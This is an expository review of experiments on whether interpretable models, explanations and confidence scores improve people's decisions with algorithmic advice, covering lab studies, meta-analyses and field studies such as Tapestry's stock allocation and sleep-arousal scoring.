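If interpretable models improve decisions, one reason should be that people who can see how a model works are better at noticing its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which reports four experiments with 3,800 people. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not change them to fit the results.

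### Apartment prices with the formula shown or hidden

The researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them to estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. Four groups also saw a model's predicted price, while a fifth had no model. For two of the four groups, the model used only the number of bathrooms and floor area, and for the other two it used all eight facts. In each pair, only one group could see the model's formula.

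The researchers rounded both models' predictions to the nearest $100,000 and picked apartments for which the rounded predictions were identical. To build the models, they first fitted a linear model to two variables, bathrooms and floor area. They then added six variables to make the second model, fitting only the new weights and keeping the starting value and the first two weights unchanged. Each model explained 82 per cent of the variation in prices.

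Every group received the same advice about the same apartments, so this design isolates the effect of presentation. When researchers instead compare users of a rule list with users of a random forest, the two models usually differ in accuracy and in which cases they get wrong, so any difference between the users could come from those differences rather than from readability. However, the experiments cannot show what happens when the readable model is less accurate.

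In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each, and then moved on to twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. These are the average results for the ten ordinary apartments:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their own estimate and the model's | Error in their own estimate |
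|---|---|---|---|
| Two variables, formula shown | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight variables, formula shown | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two variables, formula hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight variables, formula hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the short formula were much better at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable black box, and their own estimates were no more accurate. All four groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model, whose average error was about $200,000.

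The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced small apartments that had several. One was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. People who could see the formula valued it at about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.31 million for people who could not. The apartment had no true price, but the model's figure was clearly too high, so the people who saw the formula had corrected it less. The other was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and the people who saw the formula made larger errors on it too. People with no model did better on it than those who had one.

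The researchers had expected the opposite. To check whether New York's unusual prices had caused the result, they divided all prices and fees by ten and repeated the experiment with 750 new people. The main findings were the same.

### The evidence for information overload

The third experiment changed the order of events. A thousand people estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model with a standard formula:

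weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.3 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The weight was about the same whether the model was short and visible or long and hidden. This time, people who saw the formula corrected the model's large mistakes as well as everyone else did.

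The researchers considered two reasons for the change. One was information overload. A screen full of weights may distract people from the apartment itself, and people who had already studied each apartment were less likely to overlook the odd ones. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who saw the short formula guessed the prediction more accurately, and because the model overpriced the odd apartments, their guesses for those apartments were too high.

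A fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-variable model. Half the participants saw a message marking the strange apartments as possible outliers.

| Apartment | Formula shown, no message | Formula hidden, no message | Formula shown, with message | Formula hidden, with message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bathrooms, 726 sq ft | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
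| 3 bathrooms, 350 sq ft | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the message, people who saw the formula once again corrected the model less, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot fully explain this. With the message, the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. Overload would produce this pattern. It also fits the first two experiments, where people who saw the eight-variable formula had the most to read, were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the largest errors in their own estimates. The difference in the errors of their estimates was small, at most $16,000 in the first experiment, or about 1 per cent of the average price, and the researchers looked for it only after seeing the other results.

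A visible formula might instead make a price look justified. A message about outliers would weaken that impression too. The experiments did not record what people looked at or how they reasoned, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

The same formula was useful to the researchers. They designed the three-bathroom apartments after seeing from the weights that the model put an unreasonable value on bathrooms, much as Caruana's team found the asthma term in the pneumonia model. They knew what to look for and had time to study the formula. The participants had a few minutes for the whole set of apartments and were paid a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of accuracy, so they had little reason to study it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, though they did not test this.

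### Measuring explainability by asking users

Researchers can also test interpretable models by checking whether people understand them better than black boxes. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues did this in two surveys of 168 people each (*It's Just Not That Simple*, 2022). In one, people who worked in school education saw models that predicted whether Portuguese students would fail their final year. In the other, people who worked in property saw models that predicted whether houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000.

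Each participant saw one interpretable model and one black box, in random order. The interpretable model was a decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear regression, shown as a formula. The black box was a random forest. Some people saw it with charts from SHAP, a post-hoc method that estimates how much each variable raised or lowered a particular prediction. For each model, participants did two tasks and then rated how well they had understood the system:

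1. Given the facts about one student or house, say what the model would predict.
2. Name the variable that mattered most to the model overall.

On both tasks, any difference between the interpretable models and the black boxes was small enough to be due to chance. Participants in both surveys rated the interpretable models as more confusing.

Results did vary between individual models. The linear formula helped people name the most important variable but not anticipate the model's prediction. People were worst at naming that variable when they saw the decision tree. In the education survey, 87 of the 91 people who saw the forest with SHAP charts correctly chose the student's first-year grade, compared with 65 of the 83 who saw the tree. In the housing survey, people who saw the tree mainly chose one of three variables, which got 30, 24 and 20 votes. Many picked a variable at the top of the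 diagram or at the end of a branch, although the researchers had told them which variables mattered.

Bell and colleagues gave all participants, including those who saw the black box without SHAP charts, a list of variables shaded by importance. The list revealed the answer to the second task and gave a hint for the first. They therefore showed that a diagram or formula added little to such a list, but not that people can understand a black box they know nothing about. Their models could also disagree about the same student or house, unlike the models in the apartment experiments, so some predictions may have been easier to guess than others.

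About a third of the time, participants said they were confused. In the education survey, confused people did worse at anticipating the model's predictions, except with the bare black box. Bell and colleagues see this as a sign of information overload. It could also mean that people who found the task hard blamed the system.

In the same study, the best black box was 89 per cent accurate in each setting and the best interpretable model 88 per cent. But a school that can tutor only a quarter of its students cares more about precision in the top quarter, the share of the students it selects who are going to fail. On that measure, the best model of each kind reached 77 per cent in education. In housing, where assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses, the best black box reached 85 per cent and the best interpretable model 78.

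Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be both the most accurate models and the easiest to explain. Their housing data do not show that any single model was both. An ensemble of boosted trees scored 85 per cent, but no participant saw it. The random forest that participants saw scored 78 per cent, the same as the decision tree.

### Explanations on top of a confidence score

People may understand a model well and still decide badly with it, so the more important test is whether their decisions improve. By 2021 several experiments had reported that people decided more accurately when a model explained its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the model alone was more accurate than the person and the model together. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 51 per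 cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with a model's help, while the model alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When the model is that much better, anything that makes people defer to it raises their score, even if they have learned nothing about when it is wrong.

To remove this advantage, the researchers chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, and answering 20 reasoning questions of the kind found in the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The model was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the reasoning questions. In pilot studies, people alone had scored 85 to 87 per cent on the reviews and 67 per cent on the reasoning questions.

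One group worked alone, and one saw the model's answer with a confidence score. The other groups also saw explanations, which took several forms:

- highlighted words that supported the model's answer
- highlighted words for both possible answers
- an adaptive version that gave the case for the alternative only when the model was unsure

For the reviews, some explanations came from a post-hoc method and others from a researcher who picked out convincing phrases. For the law test, a researcher wrote or adapted all the explanations. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned a bonus for exceeding 90 per cent accuracy, which they could not do by copying the model.

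People who saw only the model's answer and confidence score did better on all three tasks than people or the model alone. On beer reviews they were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people alone and 84 per cent for the model. Adding explanations made no significant difference on any task. On beer reviews, people who saw the model's answer explained were right 88 per cent of the time.

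This average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law-test questions, explaining only the model's answer led people to accept it more often whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When the model was wrong on book reviews, however, explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5 per cent over the confidence score alone. The researchers suspect that most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were obvious to people, who learned to be wary of it.

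Adaptive explanations made people agree less often with the model when it was unsure, as intended, but their decisions were no more accurate. A person who doubts the model's answer still has to work out the right one. People still liked the adaptive explanations that a researcher had written. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw them found the model's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the confidence score. About 5 per cent of people said they had used the explanations to check the model's reasoning, and 9 per cent said they had used them to read faster.

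These explanations came from outside a black box, so the main study did not test interpretable models. A pilot study came closer by using a logistic regression, which is a readable model, and highlighting the words to which the model itself gave the most weight. With 50 people in each group, the highlights did not significantly change accuracy, and people again relied on the model more even when it was wrong.

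### Do levels of confidence carry the benefit?

The results fit the argument that extra levels in a model's output can improve decisions even when nobody can follow how the model works. In each set of 50 reviews, the model was right on 24 of the 25 about which it was more confident and on 18 of the other 25. Suppose people accepted the confident answers and judged the other reviews for themselves. If the less certain reviews were no harder for people than the rest, accuracy on beer reviews would be

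0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.89,

which is what people achieved with the confidence score. The same calculation for book reviews gives 92 per cent, and the average across all groups that had the model's help was 91.

That agreement doesn't prove that people followed this rule. Only 22 per cent of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed mentioned using the confidence score, and 6 per cent described a threshold above which they trusted the model. The study also had no group that saw the model's answer without its confidence score, so although it shows that explanations added little to the score, it can't show how much the score itself contributed.

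### A reanalysis of the same answers

Other researchers have since analysed these data again. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, separated the questions the model had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. They compared people who had the model's help, with or without explanations, with people who worked alone. They also calculated how well an ideal selector would do. This selector takes the model's answer whenever it is right and otherwise gives the answer an unaided person would have given. The share of the available gain that people achieved is then

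(accuracy with help − accuracy of the better member alone) / (ideal accuracy − accuracy of the better member alone).

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Law-test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| Model alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Person with the model's help | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Ideal selector | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Share of the available gain achieved | 38% | 36% | 21% |
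| Change from person alone when the model was right (points) | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Change from person alone when the model was wrong (points) | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

On each of the 23 questions the model got wrong across the three tasks, people did worse with its help than without it. They did better overall because the model was right more often than wrong. If a model's right and wrong answers changed people's accuracy as much as they did for book reviews, a model that was right less than about 63 per cent of the time would make people do worse than they would alone. But people would probably learn to trust such a model less.

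People also differed widely in how readily they deferred to the model. On two of the tasks, they varied in this nearly as much as in how well they judged the questions overall. The accuracy of someone who defers heavily depends largely on the model's accuracy, so a single accuracy figure cannot separate good judgement from a habit of agreeing.

The original analysis had treated the chosen questions as fixed. To test whether the results would hold for other questions of the same kind, Riedl and Weidmann then treated them as a sample from a larger pool. The advantage over the better member was 3.6 points for book reviews and 4.8 for beer reviews, both clearly above zero. For the law test it was 4.2 points, but the plausible range was from a loss of 2.1 to a gain of 9.9. That test had only 20 questions, 7 of which the model got wrong, so a different selection could have reversed the result.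 The harm on questions the model got wrong held up on all three tasks.

### When people can talk to the model

In those experiments the model gave a fixed answer, and people could only accept or reject it. Riedl and Weidmann's main data came from people who could talk with a model. The 667 participants answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

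People working alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the participants, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, even though Llama alone was less accurate than the people it helped. The gap between the two models was 32 points when they worked alone and about six when they worked with people.

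Part of the reason seems to be that people were selective. Some participants answered each question themselves before consulting the chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann looked at cases where either this first answer or the chatbot's usual answer was correct, but not both. They added the share of correct first answers that participants kept to the share of correct chatbot answers that participants adopted. Someone who always keeps their own answer scores 1 + 0 = 1, someone who always switches scores 0 + 1 = 1, and someone who switches at random scores 1 on average. The participants scored 1.47, so they could to some extent tell which answer was right.

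People also improved on questions counted as unsolvable for the chatbot, meaning that it got them right no more than half the time on its own. This is limited evidence, because a person who copied the chatbot's answer would still often have been right. A stricter analysis looked at questions that both the person and the chatbot were more likely to get wrong than right. On these questions, the two together did 4.6 points better than the more accurate of the two alone.

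Participants whose prompts took account of what the chatbot knew and could do gained more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. The researchers judged this skill from the prompts themselves, so the correlation may arise partly because clear prompts get better answers.

Both chatbots are black boxes, so any gains did not come from understanding how the models work internally. The contrast with the review and law-test data suggests that asking questions and checking replies may help people more than a fixed explanation does. But no one randomly assigned people from the same group to either fixed advice or conversation. The tasks, models and participants all differed, and any of these differences could explain part of the contrast.

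### Pooled results and the role of learning

The results of a single experiment depend on its task and model, so reviewers have combined many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, the experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most predate the widespread use of chatbots.

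On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but to fall short of the AI when the AI was more accurate. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the study, reports that the losses were typical of decisions, while creative tasks showed more promise.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores accounted for the differences between experiments. The result for explanations agrees with the review and law-test experiment. Displaying confidence scores did not reliably produce complementary performance, which is evidence against the view that the benefit comes from their extra levels. Many users apparently don't use the extra information well enough. The experiments also differed in many other ways, which could hide a modest benefit.

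The usual design of these experiments may be partly responsible. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind the pooled results. A typical study lasted one session, with about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether each decision was right, so participants had little chance to learn when to trust the model.

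Short tasks with paid volunteers have other limits. A participant who misprices an apartment loses nothing, while a loan officer may have to answer for a default. Participants also have to look at the model's output, so the experiments can't show whether people would choose to use it in their work. Rare errors are almost impossible to study this way, because if a model is wrong once in 100 cases, about three-quarters of people who see 30 cases will never see a mistake. Researchers therefore use models that fail often or add strange cases on purpose, so they learn little about people who have seen a system be right for months and have stopped checking it. Professionals may also behave differently from volunteers.

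Ten of the 74 studies provided feedback, yielding 98 of the 370 results, so Berger and colleagues could examine it. They measured the gap between the combination and its better member in standard deviations. A negative number means that the combination did worse. The figures in brackets are 95 per cent ranges.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
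| Results with explanations | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Without feedback, people who saw explanations clearly did worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. With feedback they seem to have done better, but that group has only 24 results and the uncertainty range includes zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience which ones to believe. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

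This comparison cannot establish whether feedback makes explanations useful. In the review and law-test experiment, participants received feedback after every case, and those who saw explanations beat both the model and unaided people, which fits the favourable pattern. But participants who saw only a confidence score did just as well. Studies that provide feedback may also differ from the others in their tasks, payments or models. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to vary feedback and explanations at random in the same experiment, but none of the 74 studies varied feedback.

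## Field studies, professional users and stated preferences

Researchers have seldom tested interpretable models with professionals doing their own jobs. In one such test, at a fashion company, the interpretable model led to worse decisions.

### Stock allocation at Tapestry

In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) report a field experiment at Tapestry, the New York company behind the brands Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. The experiment compared two algorithms for advising the company's allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. If they send too few, the shop loses sales, and if they send too many, the goods sit unsold.

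In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT Sloan, Brown reports that the two algorithms differed in more than readability. For half of the decisions, allocators saw recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, they saw recommendations from a machine learning model that was harder to follow, used 16 weeks of data, and accounted for promotions and holidays.

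Anyone can work out the simple rule by hand. Suppose it gives last week's sales a weight of 0.5 and the two weeks before that 0.3 and 0.2. For a shop that sold 10 handbags last week, 6 the week before and 5 the week before that, it recommends

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.8,

or about 8 handbags. An allocator can see that last week's sales pushed the figure up, decide that a tour group must have visited, and send 5 instead. If the allocator is right, the shop avoids three unsold bags. If demand has really risen, it runs out.

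DeStefano and colleagues found that when allocators felt very uncertain, they accepted fewer recommendations from the simple rule than from the opaque model and made worse decisions, even though the two algorithms performed about equally well. Brown reports that overruling the simple rule led to more empty shelves, fewer items sold and lower revenue. This evidence from real sales shows that people can perform worse with an interpretable model than with a black box that is about as accurate on its own.

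To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten who made the decisions, two managers and two of the algorithms' developers. When the simple rule's recommendation surprised allocators, they often made up an explanation of how the sales figures had produced it, then overruled it on that basis. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, because the allocators thought they understood the process better than they did. With the opaque model, they could see no reasoning to dispute. In the loan officer's case, a modest tendency to overrule the clear model in this way was enough to eliminate its advantage.

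The allocators also knew that colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, which the researchers think reassured them. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of colleagues' involvement and a model whose workings nobody could examine. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two factors, because the opaque model had both.

The difference in data also complicates the comparison. An allocator who knew that a holiday was coming had good reason to correct a rule that ignored holidays. Comparing the algorithms where they performed equally well removes part of this problem, but staff who had learned that the rule was crude might have kept overruling it even where it did well.

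### One algorithm, explained in different ways

A later experiment avoided both complications by giving everyone the same algorithm. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) recruited 609 college graduates online to run an imaginary bread shop. In each round, participants ordered loaves before knowing the day's demand, which varied at random. For 30 of the rounds, most participants chose a quantity, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then kept their own figure or adopted the algorithm's.

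What they knew about the algorithm depended on their group:

| What people saw besides the recommendation | Share of rounds in which they followed it |
|---|---|
| General information about AI | 45.2% |
| Why the algorithm makes its recommendations | 46.5% |
| How it calculates them, step by step | 39.9% |
| Both the why and the how | 35.7% |
| Its running profit next to their own | 48.2% |

People who saw both explanations followed the algorithm clearly less than those who saw neither. The drop for those who saw only the step-by-step explanation was small enough to be due to chance. Ignoring the advice was usually a mistake. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the algorithm, and on average participants could have earned about 10 per cent more by following it every time.

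Altintas and colleagues suspect that seeing the calculation made people believe they could do it better themselves. The interviews at Tapestry suggested something similar. If so, readability can reduce acceptance even when no colleague has vouched for the alternative. But the effect was fairly small, and the participants were not professionals. They also had no information about demand that the algorithm lacked, whereas an allocator may know a shop well.

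### Scoring sleep recordings

Results from sleep medicine look more favourable to transparency. In Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, eight professional sleep scorers searched overnight recordings for arousals, brief disturbances of sleep that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. The recordings included brain waves, breathing, pulse and leg movements. A neural network suggested where arousals began. The scorers used its suggestions either from the start or as a check after scoring the recording unaided. They worked each way once with a black-box version of the system and once with a transparent version.

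The transparent version ran on the same neural network, so it was not an interpretable model in the sense of a rule list or a small tree. It added several displays:

- the network's confidence at every moment, with the threshold above which it suggests an arousal
- the most likely starting point of each suggested arousal
- a post-hoc explanation of each suggestion, marking the parts of the signals that influenced the network most
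- a chart of which signals mattered most overall

Any benefit could therefore have come from the confidence scores instead of the explanations. The scorers rated the two about equally helpful, giving the running confidence display 8.5 out of 10 and the explanations of single suggestions 8.4. One scorer missed having the confidence scores when using the black box.

Kraft and colleagues measured the scorers' work by F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of marked arousals that are real, and recall is the share of real arousals that the scorer marked:

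F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a recording contains 100 arousals and a scorer marks 80 places, 60 of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. The main analysis counted an arousal as real if the hospital expert who originally scored that patient had marked it. The network had been trained on the same hospital's marks for other patients. By this standard, the scorers' average F1 was 0.42 unaided and 0.56 after they checked their work against the network's suggestions, still below the 0.70 of the network alone.

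The researchers compared the two versions by dividing the team's F1 by the network's own F1 on the same recording. This relative F1 was about 18 per cent higher on average with the transparent version, and about 30 per cent higher when scorers used that version as a later check.

| Version | When scorers used it | Team's F1 | Network's F1 alone | Relative F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
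| Black box | from the start | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 minutes |
| Transparent | from the start | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 minutes |
| Black box | as a later check | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 minutes |
| Transparent | as a later check | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 minutes |

Most of the 18 per cent comes from dividing by a smaller number. Each row of the table comes from a different patient's recording, and the network happened to do worse on the two recordings in the transparent rows. With both uses pooled, the team's F1 was 0.57 with the transparent version and 0.55 with the black box, a difference of 4 per cent.

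Kraft and colleagues divide because a weaker network gives people less help, but they warn that the ratio reflects how closely people followed the network's suggestions and does not guarantee accuracy. When used as a later check, the transparent version had the higher F1 even before division, though that recording may have been easier to score.

The researchers also measured the scorers against a consensus of the hospital expert's marks and all eight scorers' unaided marks. By this standard, the scorers had an F1 of 0.57 both before and after they checked their work against the network. They found more arousals with its help, but they also accepted more false ones. The consensus favours unaided work a little because it includes the scorers' own unaided marks. Still, the experts agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance, so the gain on the hospital's standard may mean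 only that the scorers picked up the habits of the people whose marks had trained the network.

When checking their work, scorers generally added more of the network's suggestions with the transparent version than with the black box. This resembles the over-reliance in laboratory experiments where people saw a model's answer explained. Explanations and confidence scores seem to have made these scorers follow advice more, whereas a readable rule made staff at Tapestry follow it less.

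The transparent version also took about twice as long to use. The difference would probably be smaller in daily work, because the researchers required participants to study the explanations, and the scorers sped up once they knew the explanations.

### Other comparisons of explained and unexplained advice

Studies like this are rare. Reviews cited by Kraft and colleagues found that only about 20 per cent of evaluations of explanation methods involve users, and about 5 per cent involve the intended users doing their real task.

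Two medical studies suggest that the benefit of an explanation depends on its type and on the doctor. Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for radiologists reading images with an AI's help. Those shown which features of the image had led to the AI's advice became more accurate, and more open to the advice, than those shown a typical example of the diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. If that holds generally, tests on novices will overstate how much explanations help the senior staff who often make the final decision.

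Explanations may also change behaviour without telling people anything true about the model. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with no expertise to decide whether prisoners should get parole. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. With the chart, their decisions were less biased than when they decided alone, and marginally fairer than with the recommendation alone.

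But the researchers had produced the charts with a random number generator, so the charts could not have helped participants by showing them how the AI worked. A warning about bias may have made participants more careful, much as random highlights seem to have made people read hotel reviews more closely. To rule out this effect, a study that compares advice with and without explanations also needs a group that receives meaningless explanations. Neither the sleep study nor the Tapestry experiment had such a group.

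### What people say they would give up

Designers sometimes justify interpretable models by saying that users want them. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, measured how much accuracy people would give up for an interpretable model. Their system pairs a black box with a rule list and lets the user choose between them for each case. The rules come in order of decreasing accuracy, so a user can rely on the best few and leave the remaining cases to the black box.

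To find a good list, the computer draws a curve of overall accuracy against the share of cases that the rules decide, and maximises

area under the curve − α × number of rules,

where α sets the penalty for each extra rule. In one example, which predicted whether young people would commit offences, the first rule covered 84 per cent of cases and was right as often as the black box, at 93.3 per cent. The last rule covered under 3 per cent of cases and was 19 percentage points less accurate than the black box on them. Using the rules for everyone would cost about 1.1 points of accuracy overall, and that last small group accounts for nearly half of the loss.

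The researchers then surveyed 154 people, mostly computer science and business students, and excluded ten who failed attention checks. Each of the others saw 12 predictions about income, credit or reoffending. For each prediction, they saw a rule and the estimated accuracy of both the rule and the black box, then chose which of the two to use.

About 80 per cent of participants accepted the rule when its accuracy was up to 4 per cent lower than the black box's in relative terms. For example, if the black box were right 80 per cent of the time, the rule would be right 76.8 per cent of the time. At a loss of 5 per cent, roughly another fifth of the participants switched to the black box. At least 30 per cent still chose the rule at a loss of 25 per cent, when it would be right 60 per cent of the time in the example above.

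The exact thresholds are unreliable. The survey covered the whole range of accuracy losses with only 18 questions, so the sudden drop between 4 and 5 per cent may be due to a few rules that looked implausible. The participants also risked nothing by choosing badly. But if the figure of 4 per cent is roughly right, most people would accept the loss of accuracy from using a good interpretable model on many tabular datasets. On the FICO loan data, for example, the seven-leaf tree was about 0.4 per cent less accurate than boosted trees.

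Pan and colleagues conclude that users should choose between the rule and the black box themselves. The survey supports this as a way to satisfy users, whose preferences varied widely, but it does not show that they would choose well. A user who picks the rule whenever it looks sensible is acting much like an allocator who judges a recommendation by how it was produced, which lowered sales at Tapestry.

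Other studies recorded both what people said and how they performed, and the two often diverged:

- Sleep scorers rated the transparent version 9.0 out of 10 for usefulness and the black box 7.4. All eight said that the explanations helped them check suggestions. By the consensus standard, their F1 did not improve with the network's help.
- Six of the eight preferred to have suggestions from the start. Their total counts of arousals, on which doctors base a diagnosis, were closer to the hospital's when the suggestions came later, though each condition used a different recording.
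- One scorer remarked that work went much faster with the transparent version. As a later check, it took that person about twice as long as the black box.
- The scorer who thought the network had marked 95 per cent of arousals correctly added most of its suggestions, and had the lowest F1 of all by the consensus standard.
- In the bread shop, people whose customers' demand varied widely trusted the algorithm less afterwards than people with steady demand, by 3.8 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. They had nevertheless followed it more, in 48 per cent of rounds against 38.

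Preferences still matter, because a tool can't help if professionals refuse to use it. Seven of the eight scorers were willing to adopt the system as it was or with small changes. People may also want reasons for their own sake, for instance to explain a decision to a patient. But while a high rating for an interpretable model is evidence that people will accept it, it doesn't show that they will make better decisions with it.

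### Why the field results differ

The results from Tapestry and the sleep study conflict less than they seem to. Tapestry's allocators used either a readable rule or a different, opaque model, while the sleep study's scorers used one black box with or without extra displays. The Tapestry study measured success by sales, whereas the sleep study's largest gains were in a ratio that rises when people stay close to the network's suggestions. If Tapestry's researchers had measured only agreement with the algorithm, the opaque model would still have scored higher, but they would not have known whether agreeing with it led to better decisions.

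Another difference may explain why readability made the allocators resist advice while extra displays made the sleep scorers accept it. A scorer can check the advice against the recording. If the explanation marks a change in breathing, the scorer can look at that moment, see whether the breathing changed, and check the brain waves for an arousal. One scorer mentioned leg movements that the network had detected and the scorer had missed. An allocator cannot look up next week's sales. When the simple rule recommends 8 handbags, the three figures behind it do not show whether 8 is right, so the allocator relies on a guess about tour groups.

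The bread shop study fits this account. Participants chose their own quantity before they saw the algorithm's, just as scorers finished their own marks before a later check. Forming their own judgement first did not protect them, because they had nothing to inspect that would have shown which quantity was better. The radiologists' case also fits, since an explanation that points to part of an image gives a doctor something to inspect.

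But scorers who could check the network's suggestions against the recording still accepted many that the consensus counted as false. Medical guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves, yet the chart of the most important signals showed that the network relied most on breathing and pulse. Some scorers noticed that it used different data from what they would normally consult, and one suggested that it should give more weight to the brain waves. When experts disagree as much as these did, checking a suggestion against the recording may not give a scorer a firm answer.

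None of these studies varied how easily people could check the advice, so the account remains a conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving allocators the same readable rule for decisions where they can look up a relevant fact, such as whether last week's sales came from a single large order, and for decisions where they cannot. If the account is right, readability should improve the first kind of decision and worsen the second.
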